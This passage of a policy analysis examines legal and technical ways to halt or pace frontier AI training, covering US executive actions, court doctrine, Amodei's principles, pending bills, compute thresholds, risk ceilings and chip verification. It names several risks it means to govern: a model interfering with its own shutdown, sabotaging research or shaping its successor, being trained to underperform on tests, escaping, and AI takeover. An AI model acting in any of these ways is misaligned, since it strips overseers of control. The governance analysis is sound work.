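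Meanwhile OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6. It had not planned to restrict the model, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it did not want this to become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

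The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because the government decided which standards a model must meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could use the same unwritten power to favour one company over another, or one party over another before an election. In August the administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models but kept it secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by Protect Democracy to obtain it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

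"Licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. Nobody had legally forbidden OpenAI to launch it, but two weeks earlier the company had seen its main competitor lose two products. As long as the framework is secret, it is impossible to tell whether every later release has needed the same approval.

The June case shows that Washington can halt a release in hours without a new law, provided the company obeys. It shows much less about training, because the letter only restricted who could have or use two finished models. Anthropic's American staff could legally have gone on training successors to those models that same weekend. A private request might get a company to stop a run, just as one got OpenAI to delay a launch, but a run, unlike a launch, can go ahead without outsiders knowing.

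### How a stop order would fare in court

If the government stretched an export or emergency statute to cover domestic training, the company could invoke the major questions doctrine, under which judges want clear words from Congress before they accept that a statute gives the executive a power of great economic or political importance. Chief Justice Roberts used the doctrine in the tariff case, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him, according to a summary by NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. The other three justices in the majority reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, therefore considers the doctrine's future far from settled. A president acting without any statute would have a weaker case. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the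 steel mills without authority from Congress. A new law that plainly covered training would remove most of this problem.

Free speech is a smaller obstacle to stopping a run than to stopping publication. Courts are very hostile to rules that forbid publication, and in the 1990s a federal appeals court treated encryption source code as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends including speech protections in any licensing law. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave only a narrow path to federal regulation of models whose weights anyone can download.

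Training looks more like conduct than speech, since it consists of arithmetic in a data centre and communicates nothing until somebody uses the result. Recent Supreme Court cases also give regulators some encouragement. In January 2025 the Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American platforms, a ruling that The Nation (2025) called very good news for AI regulation. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* found that in two social media cases almost every justice was sceptical that using AI tools was protected speech, at least in that setting. A licence would be far more vulnerable to legal challenge if officials made it depend on the political views in a model's output. The Center for American Progress fears this from an administration that has already issued an order against "woke AI".

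Companies could also argue that a pause takes their property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. But in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically count as a taking. Judges instead weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. A company that could keep serving customers during a pause would have a weak claim.

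### What Amodei asked Congress for

In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block a release, and could also block training or use inside the company.
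3. Every frontier company would have to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic already does.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One form is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build the next.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle would supply the power that the June letter lacked. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei would allow a model to be blocked when it poses "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined administrative process that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions. Amodei still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he means the power to apply to individual models. But an agency with that power could refuse every run above some level of capability,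 which would in effect be a pause. Amodei's fifth principle would partly do this, by using capability thresholds to block models whose safety and security had not kept up (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*).

Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and the AI Futures Project has floated about nine months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, during which a new frontier model may do safety and security work but not capability research. If a company finishes a much stronger model every 120 days, a 14-day wait leaves each model 106 days to help with its successor, and a 90-day wait leaves 30. The older model can keep helping during the wait, so the effect depends on how much better the new one is at research. Companies could also improve their models in many small steps and argue that none was "significantly" more capable than the last.

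### Bills in Congress, and moratoria on data centres

Several bills would give the government new powers, but none had become law by early December.

| Bill | Main power | Would it stop training? | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bans superintelligence; pauses advanced development until a new agency has rules | Yes | Announced 3 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Suspends or limits models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | Perhaps | Sent to House committees 23 July 2026 |
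| AI Kill Switch Act | Orders a shutdown after an incident | Not expressly | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Requires Energy Department tests before release | No | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Halts construction of data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards | Only indirectly, by limiting future compute | Sent to a Senate committee 25 March 2026 |

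Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. His bill with Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives the clearest power over training but defines superintelligence very loosely. The definition covers any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet that test. A new agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, and companies that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

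The FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, 2026) comes from a Republican and has a better chance of attracting both parties. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), from a Democrat's office, describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules and license outside verifiers. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* reports that the bill counts harm as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of property damage. The bill's emergency power applies to "models", and a court might have to decide whether a half-trained network is one. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded that the bill had not moved beyond the two House committees. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the bill would displace parts of state AI laws in California, New York and Illinois and dropped the whistleblower protection in an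 earlier proposal.

The AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, 2026) would let the homeland security secretary order a company to stop running a model after a "covered incident", such as a model interfering with its own shutdown or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The bill covers systems whose training compute would cost over $100 million, but only when the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them the year before. It would not cover a model that a company keeps for its own researchers, and the secretary could not use it to stop a dangerous training run that hasn't yet caused an incident.

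All of these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats then take control of both chambers, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, promised to make AI a top priority. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects vetoes, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate.

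Opponents of data centres have had more success locally. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium on new ones in August 2025, and counties and towns in Georgia, Indiana and Michigan have also passed temporary bans. Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium on large data centres in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it. The federal *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Congress Docket, 2026) has had no recorded action since the day it was introduced. Local governments mostly adopt moratoria in response to complaints about electricity, water and noise. These moratoria can slow the growth of compute, but a company can build in another county and keep training on the chips it already owns.

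### European and Chinese powers

The EU AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to take a general-purpose model off the market. American law contains no such explicit power. The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and ask for access to the source code. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $60 billion could be fined up to $1.8 billion.

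The Act also requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, which may be before training ends. But Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission could therefore learn about a dangerous run in progress and have no clear power to stop it. American companies can also keep a model out of Europe, although losing that market would hurt their business.

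China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion, which in practice works as approval. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes this as a veto over which AI products citizens can use and warns that American vetting could become similar. The published rules exempt research and development that a company has not offered to the public. They concern what models tell people and don't set a procedure for halting a dangerous training run. The Chinese government has less need of a written power to do so than the American government, because companies in China seldom defy an official instruction.

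### What a licensing agency would need

To halt training, an American agency would need a statute that explicitly covers starting or continuing a run, whether or not the company ever sells the model. The statute would also have to let the agency act on evidence of danger before an incident. Officials might use such a broad power against a company they dislike, and critics of the June order propose similar safeguards. Rozenshtein wants meaningful standards and a defined process, and the Center for American Progress would add mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

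Lieu's bill has a workable timetable for appeals. The company must obey as soon as practicable, and it has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary has five days to answer, and the company can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. A training order should probably also expire after a few weeks unless the agency publishes its reasons, since delay alone can ruin a competitor. Rasser asks for remedies in proportion to the problem, and Lieu's bill lists several, including throttling a model's compute, disabling one ability and restoring an earlier version.

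The agency must also be able to update its definitions. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Congress would have to pass a joint resolution to change that definition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Lieu would have the department revise its definitions every year, which suits the technology better but gives officials more discretion.

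Hiring qualified staff may be harder than drafting the law. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained in June that the government had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts it needed, leaving an "almost vibes-based system" (PYMNTS). Most people who can judge a frontier training run work for the companies that do them, often for more than any civil servant earns. Congress could exempt the agency from normal salary limits and cover the cost with licence fees, as it does for nuclear regulation. Private verifiers like those in the FRONTIER Act would also help, but the agency should assign them, because an auditor chosen by the company has a reason to be lenient.

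Inspectors would need notice before a large run starts, the right to test unfinished versions of the model, and permission to question staff without a manager present. Parekh compares Amodei's embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Employees would need legal protection when they report a hidden run, since they may be the only people who know about it.

To deter violations, fines would have to be much larger than most of those proposed. A House draft described in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* set fines of $1 million per violation. Lieu's bill allows up to $20 million for each day that a company defies an order, or up to $7.3 billion a year. If early release is worth $50 billion, as in the invented example earlier, and the agency catches half of all violations, the fine must exceed $100 billion to make cheating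 unprofitable. Suspending a company's right to sell its existing models would be a stronger threat. Criminal liability would add a personal penalty for executives that shareholders can't bear for them.

All this takes time to set up. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its main rules, and the agency would still have to license verifiers after that. If the law passed on the first day of Gan's 18-month run-up, the main rules would be ready about a third of the way through.

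## What the rule would limit

Even an agency with all these powers would need a rule based on something it could measure. If the law only told companies not to make AI more dangerous, they would argue with the regulator over whether a half-trained model was dangerous. The rule could instead limit the size of a training run, the share of chips that may be used for research, the age of the models that help with that research, the risk itself, or the time a violator would need to reach a dangerous level. The quantities that are easiest to measure generally track the danger least closely.

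### Training thresholds

MIRI's draft agreement for a worldwide halt, by Scher and colleagues, would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval from inspectors, who would see the code and data and check that the developer used only training methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement, because people have already downloaded the weights of many of them.

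These limits are low. The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute that triggers notification in the European Union and a hundredth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one at that scale. The drafters chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute makes training dangerous, and to leave a margin for better algorithms.

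They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and a test afterwards may come too late. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that tests for dangerous abilities miss the dangers nobody has thought of. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technical obstacle to defining a compute threshold but think capability thresholds still need significant work.

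A company could simply not report a run, so MIRI's draft also limits the chips that anyone may keep outside monitored sites. The limit is the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, a coarse number format that works for much AI training. If the chips achieve half of that in practice, 16 of them manage

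16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

They would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to cross the lower threshold by accident, and a secret group would need a long time to cross the upper one.

The limit on further training, which produces most reasoning and agent skills, is much easier to break. Someone with a downloaded model could reach that limit, 10²³ FLOP, in 73 days on the same 16 chips, without owning a cluster that has to be monitored. The drafters say the chip limit might have to fall to eight, which would double that time.

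All these numbers would limit capability less as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, after t years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained with 3ᵗ × 10²⁴ FLOP today.

| Years after setting the limit | Today's equivalent of a 10²⁴ FLOP run | Time for 16 chips to match today's 10²⁴ FLOP run |
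|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 81 days |
| 4 | 81 × 10²⁴ | 9 days |

Actual progress is less steady than the table shows. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at the average rate. The average also comes from a period when people did almost all the research, and AI models now do a growing share of it. MIRI's draft therefore restricts algorithm research as well as training. MIRI says restricting research is normally a bad idea, but thinks that without this restriction even consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

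Regulators can also lower the threshold as algorithms improve. In MIRI's draft, the head of a technical body can do so at once if there is a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both accept it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests giving models a broad set of capability tests and adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a known score with less compute than before. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 10²² FLOP in four years to keep covering equally capable models, and 16 chips can do a run of that size in little more than a week. The chip limit would then have to fall too, and Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

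A limit on training also does not cover improvements that need no training. A model often does better when it uses more computation to answer a question, and MIRI's definition of training excludes anything that does not change the model's parameters, such as a better prompt.

Barnett and colleagues (2025) also describe a moratorium on making new AI chips. Rival states could verify it fairly easily because only a few dozen very large factories make advanced chips. But it would leave every existing chip in use. Forecasters at the time expected the world's AI compute to grow tenfold in two years, so a moratorium would achieve less the longer governments wait.

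### Reserving compute for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals would limit what companies do with the chips they already own. Under the simplest option, all compute would go to outside customers. Auditors with about as much access as a trusted employee would check that the customers were real and that no chips were training a model. The project regards this as a stopgap that needs almost no preparation.

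A company could still prepare for the rule to end by paying an outside firm to generate training data with its models and send the data back, or by saving its customers' conversations to train on later. The project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on customer data. It has no remedy for companies that stockpile data before the rule starts, or for engineers who keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

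Another option would require at least 70% of compute to go to customers and at least 25% to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. According to figures collected by Gan (2026) in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, paying customers accounted for at most 27–38% of Anthropic's compute spending, and safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. If everything that didn't go to customers was research, safety had about 4% of the total and capability research had 58–69%. On that assumption, the rule would cut the capability share by more than 90% and multiply the safety share by about six.

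Progress would slow by much less than 90%. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of the compute devoted to it, that a company's stock of chips doubles every six months, and that half of it normally goes to capability research. The run-up that takes 18 months at full speed would then take

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50 / x)) months

where x is the percentage of compute left for capability research. With x at 5, the run-up takes 33 months. The AI Futures Project expects some safety research to improve capabilities too, by as much as another 5% of compute would. That makes x equal to 10 and shortens the run-up to 28 months. The rule therefore buys between 10 and 15 months, and the project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted completely.

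Most of that extra time comes early. If chips double every six months, a company limited to 5% has as much compute for capability research after 20 months as 50% would have given it on the first day. The AI Futures Project admits that extra time would be most valuable late in the run-up, when the models are more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. It wants the government to measure capability regularly and tighten the limits if progress is too fast. Companies might respond by training models to do badly on the tests, though the project thinks auditors could probably detect this.

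The result also depends on safety research producing useful knowledge. Gan tested a similar rule, with 7.7% of compute for capability research, and found that it raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research produces none.

### Why publish the safety research

A minimum share for safety research gives companies a reason to relabel their other work as safety. The boundary between the two is unclear even to honest researchers. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. The company also knows far more about the project than any auditor does.

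The AI Futures Project's answer is to make companies publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety compute, with limited exceptions. Suppose (the figures are invented) a company secretly uses $1 billion of safety compute to find an improvement that will win it $3 billion of business from its rivals. Passing the work off as safety research is profitable if the company can keep the improvement to itself. If it has to publish, its rivals adopt the improvement too, and it has spent $1 billion without gaining an advantage. Auditors then only have to check that the research is public, rather than judge what it was for.

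*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of competing AI companies, examines the extreme case in which every company publishes all its capability findings at once. Each company's research then advances every company's frontier, so the company bears all the danger its research adds. Monitoring how much compute goes to safety does not have this effect, because it makes no findings public.

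Publication can also hinder safety research. A company that must publish its experiments will not want to run them with its best code, so researchers may end up studying methods that nobody at the frontier uses. Foreign competitors can also read the results. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold code that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions. It would start with about 5% of compute, a share small enough to do no great harm even if companies spent all of it on capability research. The share would rise to 25% once the arrangement was producing more safety results than capability gains.

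This seems a sensible way to begin, but publication removes only the reward for cheating. A company that must spend a quarter of its compute on work it cannot keep secret has little reason to do that work well. The project also considers having auditors decide what counts as safety research and estimate each company's commercial gain from it, but this would require the hard judgment that publication avoids.

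### Older models for AI research

The AI Futures Project's third option limits which AI models can help with AI research. Companies could train any models they liked, but could only use models for AI research that had finished training at least nine months earlier. The project suggests choosing either this rule or the minimum shares, not both.

The rule would delay when a model could sabotage research or secretly shape its successor to share its aims. The public would also get new models before the company's own researchers could use them, which would give outsiders time to notice problems. People who doubt that AI can speed up AI research much have little reason to object, since they would expect the rule to slow hardly anything.

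Auditors would have to decide which of a model's tasks count as AI research. Writing a training program clearly does, but a company might describe using the same model to build a faster database as ordinary engineering. The rule would also need to define when training ends. A company that updates its models every week could claim that its latest version was an old model with small corrections. Exceptions for safety research and testing would help researchers, but companies could mislabel other work to qualify for them.

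Nine months may not be long enough to delay progress much. In Gan's scenario, the models have to be 21 months old to delay progress by a year. Most of that delay falls late in the run-up, where the AI Futures Project wants it, but this helps only if researchers use the time well. If safety research achieves nothing, the 21-month rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, three times as much as the limit on research compute does.

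### A ceiling on the risk itself

All these rules slow progress as an indirect way to lower risk. The AI Futures Project prefers a rule that limits the risk directly, if governments can run it well. Several outside assessors would work inside each company, estimate the chance that its operations over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and combine their estimates into a weighted average. The government might then require each company to keep that average below 1% a month.

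A ceiling on estimated risk would reward precautions that a limit on compute would not. If a company used a training method that was ten times less efficient but easier to control, the assessors would lower their estimate of its risk. If a model tried to interfere with its successor's training, the company would have a reason to withdraw the model at once, whereas under a compute limit it could keep using the model within its allowance.

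The 1% comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate, which Gan also used, of a 40% chance of takeover under the ceiling. That leaves a 60% chance of avoiding it. Spreading the risk evenly over three frontier companies and the 18-month run-up gives

−ln(0.6) / (3 × 18) ≈ 0.0095

or about 0.95% a month for each company, which the project rounds to 1%. The arithmetic is right, but 18 months is the length of the run-up without the ceiling, and the ceiling is supposed to slow companies down. If the run-up lasts 30 months, three companies at 1% a month accumulate a 59% chance of takeover. To keep the total at 40%, each would have to stay below about 0.57%.

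A monthly ceiling therefore puts only a loose limit on the total risk. Gan's version allows the three companies a combined risk of 4.92% a month. Over 30 months, that permits a total risk of up to 77%, slightly more than the 75% at full speed. The risk in Gan's simulations is much lower because a company comes close to the ceiling only near the end. A risk budget for the whole run-up would limit the total directly, though a company that used up its budget early would then have to stop.

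Even 1% a month is a very high limit. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The 1% limit allows about 14,000 times that risk per hour, and the event it covers is far worse.

The main weakness is that the risk is hard to measure. Assessors have no past takeovers to learn from, so they have to rely on judgment, and the forecasts of AI catastrophe that Gan cites range from about 5% to 75%. The choice of assessors and the weight given to each could therefore decide whether a company may continue. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, already produces risk reports with the companies' cooperation, but the report the AI Futures Project cites contains no numerical estimate. The project also worries that companies would put pressure on the assessors, and that a hostile government could use the assessors to punish a company it disliked.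 Officials would find it harder to single out a company under a compute rule, because the same percentage applies to everyone and anyone with the records can check it.

### Breakout time

Another standard comes from arms control. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that it would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb. This interval, called the breakout time, was meant to give other countries time to notice and respond. For AI, the rule would set the permitted level of capability by how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from that level to a dangerous one.

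One version of the rule would keep AI development an estimated two to three years short of dangerous AI. It counts an AI as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or help someone release a deadly virus. The estimate would be very uncertain, so the target includes a margin. If regulators expect three years and are badly wrong, they may still have one year.

Unlike uranium enrichment, AI development speeds up, because better models help to build their successors. In Gan's scenario, a company at full speed covers the second half of the capability range in three months, so a pause at the halfway point would leave a breakout time of only three months. To leave a year, the pause would have to begin when companies had covered about a tenth of the range.

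Regulators could also lengthen the breakout time by limiting chips. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, a team with a quarter of the chips needs twice as long. Regulators could also order companies to delete their strongest models, but this would achieve less because teams could still start from models that anyone can download. Suppose self-improving AI is one to two years beyond the current frontier, and the best downloadable models are six to eight months behind that frontier. Deleting every stronger model would then leave a breakout time of about 18 to 32 months, which may fall short of even the two-year target.

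Breakout time is the right thing to consider, because a permitted level is safe only if others can catch cheating before it succeeds. But it would make a poor rule for companies to follow directly, because a company can count the FLOP it uses but cannot know how fast a hypothetical team would progress from its latest model. Experts also disagree about this. Within the AI Futures Project's team, median forecasts for the arrival of AI that fully automates software engineering range from 2027 to 2030. Regulators would do better to use breakout time to choose a training threshold and a chip limit, and to revise both as algorithms improve.

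### Taxes and liability instead of limits

Economists often prefer to charge companies for the harm they do and let them decide how much to produce. In the earlier hypothetical example, releasing a model early earned a company $50 billion and caused $200 billion of expected damage. A $200 billion tax on early release would make the company wait. Unlike a court, the government could collect the money before any accident, so the tax would work even though the possible damage was larger than the company's total value.

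In 1974 Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked whether a regulator should control an activity directly or set a price and leave the amount to companies. If the regulator knows everything, both methods give the same result. If it is unsure how much restraint costs the companies, the standard formula for the advantage of a tax over a limit is

σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

Here σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about that cost, c is how steeply the cost of each further cut rises, and b is how steeply the harm from each further unit of the activity rises. If b is greater than c, the result is negative and a limit is better than a tax, because a tax set slightly too low would let companies go far enough to do great damage.

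Frontier AI probably fits that case near the dangerous level. In Gan's scenario, the monthly danger of having the model, before any safety work, grows about 1,200-fold during the run-up. The argument for a limit is much weaker for today's everyday harms, such as errors in advice or extra electricity use, which grow roughly in proportion to how much people use AI.

*On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (2002) replies that Weitzman's argument for limits works only if the tax rate is fixed. A government could raise the rate as the expected harm rises, and the paper argues that such a tax beats a limit even when the government is uncertain about the harm. To tax AI this way, the government would need a schedule of expected harm, but estimates of the total risk differ by a factor of about fifteen. It would also have to decide how much to charge for a small chance of human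 extinction.

Companies also disagree about the danger. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that corrective taxes do not give the best result when developers hold different beliefs about risk and the regulator cannot observe them. They propose that the regulator decide whether a developer may release a system at once or must first test it in a restricted setting. After a test, the regulator would use the results to allow the release or withdraw the system. This would work for products, but it starts after training, so it offers no protection against a model that escapes from the company's own computers.

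Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, favours liability and finds that it outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. Courts can wait for evidence of actual harm, whereas a regulator has to guess. This is an advantage when accidents are small enough for a company to pay for and common enough for everyone to learn from, but not when the first serious accident is irreversible.

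*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be harmful. Society learns about the danger over time, and an industry that has adopted the technology may be unable to stop using it after a disaster. The best course is to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a disaster would do more harm. Companies that do not bear all the damage adopt it too quickly.

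A single rule for every industry generally does not fully correct this. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes Acemoglu and Lensman's tentative remedy as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors. Their model is about the use of AI, but most pause proposals restrict only training. The AI Futures Project's 70% minimum for customers would even increase use. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore give a good reason to learn more before making commitments that are hard to reverse, but they do not show that training is the right thing to limit.

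*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes the closest economic argument for pacing. In its model, a company learns about a technology's dangers by scaling it up and by waiting. The company may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than society does, and the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. The rule with the best worst-case result is a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as new information arrives. No tax in the model has a better worst-case result. If a company scales up more slowly than the cap allows, it does so because it sees a reason for caution, and society benefits from that caution too.

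Among the rules with this guarantee, the cap is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon later, at least when the technology advances in a finite number of steps. It is closer to the "speed limit" that Amodei wants Congress to set than to a fixed threshold or a complete halt, although it can stay at the same level for as long as the evidence is bad. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator can see how far each company has scaled up, and a company that breaks the limit will try to hide this.

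## Checking chips, data centres and research

Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap works only if somebody can see how far each company has scaled up. A government that promises to stop if its rival stops needs to see the same thing abroad. Most plans for checking start with chips, since inspectors can count them. According to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, inspectors can already verify, or will soon be able to verify, how much compute there is, where it is and how it is divided between training and inference.

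In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but that a few years of serious work would probably make it possible. The Oxford-led group deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that companies can train a large model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

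*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that owners use their declared chips as they claim, and that nobody is using undeclared chips. Both tasks depend on knowing where the chips are.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Electricity use reveals the biggest data centres and gives a rough count of the chips inside them. OpenAI disclosed that its compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats these figures as the peak draw of the computing equipment. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.5 million H100s. The count is uncertain because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI is also unsure whether the figures include the chips on which Microsoft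 serves OpenAI's models. If they don't, those chips could add another quarter to the total.

Sales records can lead inspectors to chips in smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because many small sites can work together as one. Inspectors could start right away by visiting each site, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leaves. This requires no new technology, but owners must let the inspectors in.

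Nobody knows what share of the world's chips such a search would find. In Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). A commenter on the project's follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, quotes the estimate in more detail. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal and did it competently, the project thinks there is an 80% chance that it could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

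These figures are shares of the world's compute, so they do not support Astral Codex Ten's claim that the United States could be confident of seeing at least 98.5% of *China's* chips. If China owned 15% of the world's AI compute (an assumed figure), a hidden 1.4% of the world total would be about 9% of China's compute.

A small percentage can also be a lot of computing power. Plan A's median estimate for the hidden stock equals 1.5 million H100s. At the speed assumed in the last section, these could do 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest training run that MIRI's draft allows, in about 11 minutes. The commenter worried that this many chips might be enough to build superintelligence in secret. One of the plan's authors replied that the 1.5 million does not yet account for the chance of detection, and that hidden projects can get new algorithms from outside but cannot easily get more chips. Plan A therefore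 lets monitored compute grow while restricting research on algorithms, so that a hidden project falls further behind.

This is a reasonable answer, but the estimate is still a judgment. The *Additional research for Plan A* post reports that team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. Governments could test the method before any deal by counting the chips in one friendly country and comparing the count with sales records.

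### Following new chips to declared sites

New chips are easier to follow because few companies make them. Nvidia and Huawei design many of them, and only a handful of companies, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China, can manufacture them. Under Plan A, the two governments would tell these companies to ship only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to the factories. The inspectors would have to account for every chip, including those the factory scraps. If 1% of a million chips were reported as scrap but diverted, those 10,000 chips could do 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day.

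Checks on chips are weakest today between the factory and the user. American rules already require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that enforcement has gaps at resellers and distributors. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes rules from January 2026, part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, that require chipmakers to check the identity of their customers and their customers' customers. Chipmakers must also certify that buyers have good physical security, and an outside laboratory must test the chips.

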